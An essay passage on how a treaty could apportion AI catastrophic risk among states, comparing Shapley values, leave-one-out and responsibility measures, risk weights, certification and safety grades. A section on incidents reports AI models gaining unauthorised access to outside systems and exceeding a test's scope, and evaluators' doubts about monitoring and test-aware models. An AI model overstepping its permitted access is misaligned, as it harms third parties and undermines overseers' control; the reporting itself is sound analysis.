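A frontier developer needs chips, and the chips pose no danger without a developer. If a supplier state and a developer state together create a 4% risk, and neither could create any alone, then removing either one eliminates the risk. Each state therefore has a leave-one-out contribution of 4 percentage points, and the two contributions add up to twice the actual risk. The Shapley value gives each state 2 points.

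An equal split seems less fair as more suppliers are counted. If five states rather than one each supply something essential, the developer's share falls from a half to a sixth, although its conduct hasn't changed. A treaty body could therefore reduce any developer's score by describing the supply chain in more detail.

Substitutes have the reverse effect. If either of two suppliers would have been enough, removing one doesn't change the risk, so both have leave-one-out contributions of zero and the developer is assigned all 4 points. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of the points to the developer and a sixth to each supplier. A supplier's score therefore depends on how easily others could replace it.

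Neither method matches what most experts seem to think. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, found that they held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies primarily responsible for most risks. They gave comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing infrastructure, even though the risks depend on that infrastructure. The specialists were probably judging who makes the decisive choices rather than whose withdrawal would prevent the harm.

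### When one state determines the total, or none does

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall along their own land. The sea floods everyone through the lowest stretch, so the whole island's safety depends on the height of that stretch. This is a weakest-link problem, and the barrel effect that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe has the same structure.

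AI risk could also depend on the weakest link. Suppose developers in three imaginary states hold equally dangerous models, and a criminal group needs to steal only one, so it attacks the developer with the worst security. If the risk of a catastrophic theft would be 1%, 2% or 10% depending on which developer it attacked, the total risk is 10%.

| State | Risk if attacked | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
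|---|---|---|---|
| Most careful | 1% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 2% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Least careful | 10% | 8 | 8.8 |

The Shapley values split the first point of risk equally among all three states, split the second equally between the two less careful states, and assign the other eight to the least careful state. Leave-one-out scores are more erratic. If the least careful state improved its security to match the best, the middle state's leave-one-out contribution would rise from zero to one point even though nothing in the middle state had changed.

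Hirshleifer contrasted weakest-link cases, where the lowest effort determines the outcome, with cases where only the best effort counts. The disaster risk Fudenberg and Koh describe is a harmful version of the best-effort case, because it depends on the most advanced firm. A treaty body would have to know which kind of risk it was measuring, since the state with the most advanced model may not be the one with the worst security.

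Sometimes removing any single state barely changes the total risk. In another invented case, five reckless states each pose an independent risk of 60%, so the total is 99.0%, and without one of them it is still 97.4%. Each state's leave-one-out contribution is only about 1.5 points, although together they make a catastrophe almost certain. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Shapley value gives each state 19.8 points, which fits the common view that members of a group can't all escape blame by arguing that the others would probably have caused the harm anyway.

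### What the Shapley value assumes

The general formula for the Shapley value of state i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the risk if only the states in group S are active, |S| is the number of states in that group, and n is the total number of states. The sum covers every group that excludes state i. The factorials weight each group as if states arrived in random order.

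Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, showed in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to dividing up risk:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total.
- Symmetry: two participants that add the same risk to every group get the same share.
- Nullity: a participant that never adds risk gets nothing.
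- Linearity: if two kinds of risk add up to a combined risk, each participant's shares of the two kinds add up to its share of the whole.

These conditions are reasonable, but the shares they produce are not facts about the world. Efficiency guarantees that the shares sum to the total even when most of the risk comes from an interaction, as in a race. Symmetry treats the essential chip supplier and the reckless developer alike, because v measures only the risk each group creates, not what its members knew or intended.

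### How economists divided risk among banks

Banks pose a similar problem. One bank's failure can bring down others, so the risks they pose to the financial system are not separate. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) used the Shapley value to divide the system's total risk among institutions. They measured that risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst small fraction of outcomes.

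They applied the method to 20 large international banks, using end-2007 data on each bank's size, its probability of default and how closely its fortunes followed a factor common to all of them. No single one of these was a satisfactory proxy for a bank's contribution. The bank with the fourth-largest contribution was among the smallest and least exposed to the common factor, but comparatively likely to fail.

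Banks' contributions to risk also rose more than in proportion to their size. In one of their hypothetical systems, a big bank was about five times as large as a small one but contributed about 18 times as much risk. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, later proved that, other things being equal, a bank's contribution always grows faster than its size. This happens because large banks play a disproportionately large part in the worst outcomes. The result is a reason not to assume that a state with five times the compute adds five times the AI risk, though it doesn't show that the state adds 18 times.

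The Shapley value can also give more than one answer for the same banks. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, compared two versions that divide the same total risk. When one bank lends to another, the first version assigns the risk from the loan entirely to the lender, and the second splits it equally between lender and borrower. The results differ because each version defines the risk of a smaller group of banks differently. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice over chip exporters and their customers, and their definition could shift a lot of responsibility with little scrutiny from ministers.

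### Degree of responsibility

Computer scientists have a different way to grade causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask how many other facts would have to change before one participant's action became decisive. If the answer is k, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

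The table compares this method with the others in three invented cases where a catastrophe is certain. In the third case, the catastrophe happens if total activity exceeds 50 units, and three states contribute 40, 40 and 20.

| Case | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Degree of responsibility, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and developer, both essential | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| Five developers, any one enough | 0% | 20% | 1/5 |
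| Three states over a shared threshold | 0% | 33% | 1/2 |

The degrees of responsibility sum to 2, 1 and 1.5, so they can't serve as shares. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all", despite lying between 0 and 1. The measure has an advantage over leave-one-out, since it never gives a cause a score of zero just because there were other causes. The threshold case is also a problem for any measure based on volume. The state with 20 units gets the same score as the states with 40 under all three methods, because any two of the states are enough to cross the threshold.

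A treaty has to assign duties before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" allows for this by averaging an actor's degree of responsibility over the situations the actor thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets is fully responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. For the two independent states, each with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same averaging gives each state 37.5%, which is also its Shapley value. The two methods agree when each state could cause the catastrophe by itself, but differ when it would take the states acting together.

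Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives open to an actor out of their measure, and say that a moral judgement would need both. The measure is therefore no better than the Shapley value for distinguishing a careless developer from one with no safer option.

### The missing estimates

Leave-one-out needs the fewest estimates, namely the actual risk and the risk with each state removed in turn. Even one of these estimates is very hard to produce. If American AI development stopped, the engineers and investors behind it might move to Britain or the Gulf, and China might slow down or speed up.

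As with warming, calculating the Shapley value requires a separate estimate for every possible group of states, and even ten states form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. Drafters could limit the calculation to a few important states, but they would still need estimates for scenarios nobody has studied, such as one where only China and the Netherlands were active.

Degree of responsibility can be calculated without probabilities when the facts are known, but calculating it requires a complete account of how causes combine. For AI, that account must specify whether one reckless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe or whether it would take several, and researchers disagree about this. The averaged version requires both this account and probabilities.

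Estimates of the total risk differ widely. Gan takes 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for development at full speed. Another group, Samotsvety, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These figures describe different events under different conditions. If an estimate were wrong by the same factor for every state and every group, the error would cancel out of the shares, as the climate constant k did, but errors about races and thresholds don't cancel because they change the risk for only some groups.

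Bank supervisors have daily market prices and a record of past failures, but AI has no equivalent of either. Researchers have applied Shapley values to AI risk, but not to divide it among states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the increase in modelled risk among the factors that make up an attack. Because those factors are multiplied together, the calculation uses logarithms to turn the product into a sum.

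### Shares, tiers or a list

Exact national shares of AI risk therefore can't be determined. As with methane, better data wouldn't settle which method to use, and in a race the choice of method can make a state's score several times larger or smaller.

Rough tiers are more likely to work. Tarashev and colleagues themselves advised regulators not to rely too heavily on exact figures and suggested grouping banks into a few buckets. Regulators went further and did not use modelled contributions. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) explains that such models were at a very early stage and might not be robust. The Committee averages simpler indicators, including size, complexity and links to other banks, and sorts the banks with the highest scores into buckets. The Financial Stability Board (2025) listed 29 banks, with higher capital requirements for those in higher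 buckets. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reported that the November 2026 list still used buckets. The scores measure how much damage a bank's failure would do but leave out how likely it is to fail.

Tiers would work for AI if the gaps between them were larger than the differences between the methods' estimates. For example, suppose that neither of the two racing states can do anything without chips from a third state, and that a fourth state poses a separate risk of 0.1%.

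| State | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| Each racing developer | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| Fourth state | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first three states' scores fall by more than half from one column to the other but remain at least 30 times the fourth state's. A treaty body could therefore put the three in a top tier without choosing a method. It would struggle to place states in the middle, such as one that hosts large data centres for foreign developers or publishes models a few months behind the frontier. Where risk depends on the weakest link, a state could also move from the bottom tier to the top if a dangerous model leaked from there.

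Drafters would need the least knowledge to list the states whose participation is necessary. For each state, they would ask whether the rest could keep the risk tolerable without it. In the example, suppose that a 1% risk is tolerable and chips remain available. Both developers then have to take part, since either one outside the treaty would pose a 2% risk, but the fourth state does not have to. If the supplier joined and refused to sell to outsiders, its participation could replace that of a developer that stayed out, at least until that developer found other chips. The list may therefore contain alternative groups of states, and drafters would need to judge how long a supplier's leverage would last.

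For frontier models in 2026, any plausible list of states whose participation is necessary would include the United States and China. Drafters can conclude this from the distribution of training compute and leading models, without estimating the probability of catastrophe. But a list can't show whether one necessary state should have twice the duties of another. Tiers could support a few broad levels of duty, though the ratio between them would be a political choice.

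## Adjusting the measure for safety rules and practice

Under a plain count of compute, a state's score rises when its developers run safety tests, even though the testing probably lowers the risk. The usual remedy is a risk weight, which multiplies each unit of activity by a number that reflects how safely the developer conducts it:

score = Σ (activity × risk weight)

The sum covers all the developers or training runs that a state is responsible for. A weight of 1 represents an agreed ordinary standard of care. At a weight of 0.5, each unit of activity adds half as much risk as it would under that standard, and at 1.5 it adds 50% more. A laboratory that used 110 units, 10 of them for testing, would score lower than one that used 100 and tested nothing if the first had a weight of 0.9 or less and the second had a weight of 1.

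Weights can also reverse the ranking of states. Suppose developers in state A use 100 units of compute with a weight of 0.5, and developers in state B use 40 units with a weight of 1.5. State A scores 50 and state B scores 60, so state B ranks first with less than half the compute. But if state A's true weight is 0.7, it should score 70 and rank first.

These weights are fairly mild. In the earlier example, the chance of a harmful attempt differed by a factor of ten between guarded access and published parameters, so accurate weights would have to differ by as much. The more care affects risk, the less accurate an unweighted count is, and the more harm a mistaken weight can do.

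### Christoph's compute permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Joel Christoph proposes using risk weights in a market for compute. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute for those runs over some period. Developers would obtain tradable permits measured in units of compute. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards and a low danger of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run. The regulator would audit developers at random, with escalating penalties, instead of monitoring every run in real time. Revenue from auctioning permits could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

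A run of 100 units would need 150 permits with a multiplier of 1.5 and 50 with a multiplier of 0.5. If a permit cost $1 million, a developer that moved from the higher multiplier to the lower would save $100 million on that run, and could profitably spend almost that much on safeguards.

Christoph writes about companies, but a treaty body could add up the permits that each state's developers use and treat the total as the state's score. A cap on permits would limit risk only if the multipliers were right. Suppose the regulator issues 1,000 permits and every developer qualifies for a multiplier of 0.5, so together they can use 2,000 units of compute. If their safeguards reduce risk by a tenth rather than a half, the total risk is 1,800 units under a cap of 1,000.

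Christoph warns against taking the carbon comparison too far. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and permits would have to work alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. He expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs, to stop developers from splitting their work to stay under a threshold, and to prevent governments from using the monitoring system to spy on private research. Even the European carbon market, which opened in 2005, started with too many permits, and prices crashed before regulators tightened the cap.

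The multiplier has no counterpart in the carbon market, where a tonne counts the same however careful the emitter is. Christoph doesn't mention this, and he refers only briefly to banking, which is a closer precedent.

### How banks weighted the same assets differently

Bank regulators make shareholders fund part of a bank's lending, so that losses fall on them before depositors. This funding, called capital, must be at least a set percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. If the requirement is 8%, a bank with $100 million of loans needs $8 million of capital when the loans have a risk weight of 100%, and $4 million when the weight is 50%.

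The first Basel accord, in 1988, fixed the weights by broad category. Loans to sound and shaky companies both had a weight of 100%, which gave banks a reason to prefer the shaky companies' higher interest rates. The second accord, in 2004, let large banks calculate weights with their own models of how often borrowers default, if their supervisors approved.

The banks' models gave widely different results. In January 2013 the Basel Committee published a study in which 15 banks calculated the capital they would need for identical hypothetical trading portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the figures ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. Part of the spread arose because supervisors had imposed different requirements on different banks. A second study, published that July, compared how 32 banks assessed loans to the same governments, banks and companies. Differences in method could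 move an outlying bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points from a 10% benchmark. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was.

Some of the errors also favored the banks. The economists Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* and found that borrowers defaulted more often than the banks' own models had predicted. The banks had charged those borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

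In 2017 the Basel Committee let banks keep using their own models but restricted them. It banned the models for shares, limited them for loans to large companies and other banks, and set minimum values for some inputs. It also introduced an output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would produce. If a treaty had the same floor, state A would score 72.5 instead of 50 and would rank above state B again.

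The results of the banks' models differed this much despite records of many thousands of defaults. Evaluators of frontier AI have no such record, so their results would probably differ even more.

### What the law requires

A treaty body looking for evidence of care could begin with legislation, because statutes are public and a government is directly responsible for them.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for frontier developers |
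|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
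| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before launching services that could influence public opinion |

The European rules are the most demanding for developers. They also bind foreign companies, so a European law might lead an American laboratory to take more care. A treaty body would then have to decide whether this extra care should lower the United States' weight, even though the American government did nothing to bring it about.

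California law lets each developer write the framework it must follow. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), describes the compliance framework as weaker and says that nothing in it binds the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary for flexibility. If the measure lowered the United States' weight because of California's law, companies could partly determine how much protection that reduction represented.

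State laws may also not last. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, and Mowshowitz writes that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden much existing state law.

The Chinese measures mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public, and they exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China. They wouldn't cover a model that escaped control inside a laboratory. A treaty body that only counted AI laws could therefore lower its estimate of China's contribution to risk because of rules that have little to do with catastrophe.

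AI rules almost everywhere have a gap for military AI. The EU AI Act excludes systems built only for defence or national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence because governments often keep their defence rules secret, and outsiders can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist.

Most of these laws select developers by training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers compute an imperfect proxy for risk but reasonable to use this way, as long as crossing a threshold only triggers further scrutiny and later evaluations determine the safeguards. By the same reasoning, a state's risk weight should depend on what those evaluations find and how the government responds, neither of which can be learned from the text of a statute.

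### Certifying a whole jurisdiction

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. To qualify, a state would have to write minimum international standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. The organisation would probably check whether the state's regulatory system achieved a defined set of outcomes. The Financial Action Task Force does this for money laundering, judging countries against 11 outcomes and putting those with weak controls on a grey or black list.

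In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified state would license three things:

- frontier models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP
- companies that train such models, if they can show that their systems are secure
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers

Certified states would enforce the rules through trade. They would refuse to import products that embody AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that states would enforce the rules by default and stopping would take political effort. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise suggests reserving the newest chips for participants in a scheme of frontier regulation.

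National regulators would inspect companies in their own countries, which reduces the risk that an international organisation would leak trade secrets. A small state without a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

Weights could depend on certification, with, for example, a weight of 1 for certified states and 2 for uncertified ones. The organisation would only have to decide whether a state met the standard, which is easier than deciding whether its weight was 0.5 or 0.7. But a state that barely passed would score half as much as one that barely failed, even if they were almost equally safe.

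The greater difficulty is that so few states matter. The Financial Action Task Force can blacklist North Korea with little effect on its other members, but a body that failed the United States would be asking every other state to give up most of the best AI models. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the powerful states' interests diverge, and suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries. That might persuade those states to join, but they would then help run the body that sets their own weights in the measure.

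A certificate would also give every developer in a country the same weight, and developers in the same country differ a great deal.

### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Robert Trager and Zeng Yi, then graded each company on 37 indicators. The July edition produced these results, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3:

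| Developer | Home state | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
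| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice as large. A single American average would give xAI credit for Anthropic's work, so a treaty body that used these grades should weight each developer's activity by that developer's grade before adding up the national total.

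Mistral came last although its home state applies the EU AI Act. France would get one of the largest discounts if weights depended on law, but the largest surcharge if they depended on these grades. The institute published the index a month before the European Commission could impose fines, so Mistral's grade may improve. For now, its case is a reason not to assume that strict laws make companies careful.

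Ten of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators concern sharing information, and only four concern existential safety, the domain most closely related to catastrophic risk. A company can raise its grade by publishing more, even if its models are no safer. A treaty body could use the existential safety grades alone, but six of the nine companies have an F, so those grades would barely distinguish the companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

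Someone would also have to choose a formula for converting grades into weights. The experts' grades provide no basis for that choice, which would greatly affect the results. If a drafter divided the top score of 4.3 by each company's score, Anthropic's weight would be 1.6 and Mistral's 13, so a unit of Mistral's compute would count eight times as much as a unit of Anthropic's. If the drafter instead divided each score by 4.3 and subtracted the result from 1.5, the weights would be 0.88 and 1.42, and Mistral's compute would count only 1.6 times as much.

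Weights based on grades would need frequent updates. xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh since the previous edition, while Meta has risen from sixth to fourth. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement. A state that earned a discount because of those pledges would no longer deserve it, and its government could not have stopped the companies from changing their minds.

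### What incidents reveal

Incidents are actual events, and they can expose failures that a company's documents would not. But the number of incidents a company reports depends heavily on how hard it looks for them.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which the company came across in August while preparing material for outside evaluators. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

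If each incident raised a developer's weight, Anthropic's increase would have been a third larger because it searched a second time, while a company that never searched would have had no increase. It would make more sense to raise the weight for incidents that outsiders discover first or that a company reports late.

Government testers can supply some of that outside evidence. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity exercise, affecting real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the frequency at nine of 43 test runs. The 21% rate shows that the model needed the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases, but it can't be used directly as a weight, because those safeguards were switched off and the institute had deliberately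 given the model internet access.

Safeguards can also fail without causing a noticeable incident. A cybersecurity blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests. A treaty body that had granted a discount for those classifiers would, like the company, have been wrong about them for most of a year.

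### Whether anyone has earned a discount

The strongest evidence for a low weight would come from independent experts who have examined a developer from the inside. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, has done more of this than almost anyone. Its reviews of Anthropic, the company with the best grade in the index, are a good test of whether a discount is possible yet.

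In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

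A treaty body could easily misuse a finding like this by reducing Anthropic's weight because the risk was low. The weight is supposed to reflect care, and METR attributed the low risk mostly to limited capability. If the activity score already measured capability, the company would get credit for the same limitation twice. It would also keep the lower weight when its next model was more capable, which is when the lower weight would be most dangerous.

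METR has found similar problems elsewhere. Its review of an earlier sabotage assessment (March 2026) warned that tests of a model's alignment may be less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

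METR had extensive access to private data for the November work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but rival governments would have to accept a weight without seeing why the evaluators chose it.

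They might also question the evaluators. Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A treaty could fix the last problem by giving evaluators a legal right of entry. Coverage would still be uneven, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are all American.

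Defenders of weights can answer that leaving them out is also a choice, because it gives every developer a weight of 1. That assumes care makes no difference, which is almost certainly wrong. But a discount for good practice is harder to justify than a surcharge for bad practice, because experts may not be able to show that a laboratory is safe, while they can often show that it released a model without testing it.

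### Weights that need less evidence

One way to use this asymmetry is to let weights rise above 1 but never fall below it, so that no state could lower its score with a flattering safety report. Each developer's weight would start at 1 and increase for specific failures, such as hiding an incident or leaving model parameters open to theft.

If a treaty uses shares, raising one state's weight lowers every other state's share. Two states with 100 units each have shares of 33% and 67% whether the second gets a surcharge (weights of 1 and 2) or the first gets a discount (weights of 0.5 and 1). But discounts require a developer to prove that it is careful, while surcharges require the treaty body to prove that the developer is careless. Surcharges would therefore benefit a secretive state unless refusing to provide evidence were itself a reason for one.

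Another option is to base weights only on acts that an outsider can verify. Inspectors can confirm that a company let them in, gave testers a model before release, or reported an incident within the deadline, without estimating the probability of disaster. But a developer could do all of this and still train a dangerous model. Anthropic's cooperation with METR, for example, would count in its favour, although METR was far from satisfied with what it saw. Drafters should therefore keep the rewards for such acts small, perhaps with a floor like the one for banks.

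The most cautious solution is not to multiply at all. A treaty body could publish activity and safeguards separately, as in this table for states A and B, with invented entries for safeguards:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by frontier developers | 100 units | 40 units |
| Outside testing before release | All models | None |
| Inspectors admitted | Yes | No |
| Incidents reported on time | 4 of 4 | Unknown |

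Separate rows let readers see that state A does more and state B takes less care, without having to accept that one scores 50 and the other 60. They also keep the entry "Unknown" visible, whereas a single score would have to turn it into a number. Given how thin METR found the evidence, this format is probably the most defensible for now, and a treaty body could add weights later if evaluators began to agree. It would not give negotiators a single ranking, and some would no doubt multiply the rows together themselves, using weights that favoured their own country.

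## Past conduct, present capacity and future risk as grounds for duties

A contribution score, weighted for safety or not, doesn't show why a high-scoring state should owe more or which years the score should cover. Philosophers have debated both questions in relation to climate change since the 1990s. Many of their arguments carry over to AI, but some depend on damage that has already happened.

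### Paying for one's own mess

The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), begins with the rule parents teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. If a party gains an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent, they may demand that it carry extra burdens in future, at least equal to the advantage it took. People who expect to clean up their own messes make fewer of them. Shue also thinks that leaving a mess for others to clean up treats them as servants.

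Simon Caney's *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) distinguishes two versions of this "polluter pays" principle. In the individual version, each polluter pays for the damage its own act caused. In the collective version, polluters together pay for the damage they caused together, each in proportion to its share. Only the collective version works for climate change, because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. It would also suit a danger that several states create by racing, but in a race each state's share depends on how it is calculated.

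Neumayer (2000), in *In defense of historical accountability for greenhouse gas emissions*, gives the collective version a formula. For each past year, he compares a country's emissions with what an equal share per person would have allowed:

debt = Σ [ country's emissions − (country's share of world population × world emissions) ]

He counts only the emissions from each year that are still in the air. If 100 units remain from one year, and a country with 5% of the world's people emitted 20 of them, it adds 15 units to its debt. If a country with 20% of the world's people emitted 5 of them, it gains a credit of 15. All the debts and credits sum to zero.

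The equal share is an entitlement, and Caney points out that "polluter pays" is incomplete without one, because measuring how far a country has exceeded its quota requires knowing the quota. AI has no obvious quota. Governments could agree on a tolerable level of global risk and divide it by population, but it would be strange to let India create over a sixth of the danger to everyone because it has over a sixth of the world's people. An entitlement of zero seems easier to defend, and all the risk a state creates would then count as excess.

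A common objection to the principle that polluters should pay for climate change is that many of them are dead. Shue answers that their descendants still benefit. A child born in Belgium in 1975 had advantages from industrialisation that a child born in Bangladesh that year did not. Caney replies that this abandons the principle, because someone who inherits a benefit has not polluted. Treating Belgium as one continuous polluter would avoid the problem, but Caney finds that unfair to people who had no say. He compares it to giving a boy a worse education because an ancestor went to Eton. The objection has little force for AI so far, because most of the people who built the first frontier models are alive and many still work in the industry.

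The International Court of Justice has accepted past emissions as a reason for treating states differently. But Rajamani notes that "polluter pays" was the only principle the Court considered as a guide to interpreting climate law and did not accept. Drafters of an AI treaty could therefore cite the Court to show that past contributions matter, but not to support the principle usually used to explain why.

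### What a state could have known

Caney thinks it would be extremely harsh to make a state pay for effects that nobody could have foreseen. Shue replies that this objection confuses punishment with responsibility. He argues that it would be unfair to charge an ignorant factory owner double damages, but not to charge for the actual damage. Caney answers that having to pay is still a burden, and that Shue considers only the interests of the people who would receive the money. Neumayer sides with Shue, because ignorance does not usually excuse people from civil liability and because he is dividing up a shared resource rather than assigning blame.

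*Historical Emissions* (Butt, 2016) offers a way round the dispute. Butt accepts for the sake of argument that ignorance excuses emitters, but only if knowledge would have changed what they did. If we are convinced that they would have carried on even if they had known, their successors can still owe something. Many people will resent being held responsible for what somebody else would have done, and what somebody would have done is hard to prove. Butt does not require certainty, and suggests the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt" as one possible standard of proof.

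His test is easier to apply to AI than to Victorian mill owners. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies then trained more capable models. That is good evidence that an earlier warning would not have stopped them, though it is weaker evidence about their governments.

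Most climate negotiators and philosophers who want a cut-off date choose 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. Neumayer puts public awareness in the mid-1980s, and Butt cites proposals that range from 1840 to 1995. AI has a similar range of candidates:

| Date | Event | Climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good discusses keeping an "ultraintelligent machine" under control | Arrhenius's 1896 paper on carbon dioxide and temperature |
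| May 2023 | Leading developers sign the extinction statement | None |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration | The 1992 climate convention |
| January 2025 | Experts publish the first full International AI Safety Report | The IPCC's 1990 report |

November 2023 is probably the best date from which to start counting past conduct in a treaty between states. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration that month, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, so neither government could later claim to have been unaware of the risk.

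If the treaty counted training compute, the start date of the count would matter much less than it does for climate. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the latest year accounts for 80% of all the training compute ever used, and a count that started in January 2024 would leave out less than 1% of the total by the end of 2026. The start date would matter more if the treaty counted ideas, because the same count would leave out the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

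### Who gained and who can afford to pay

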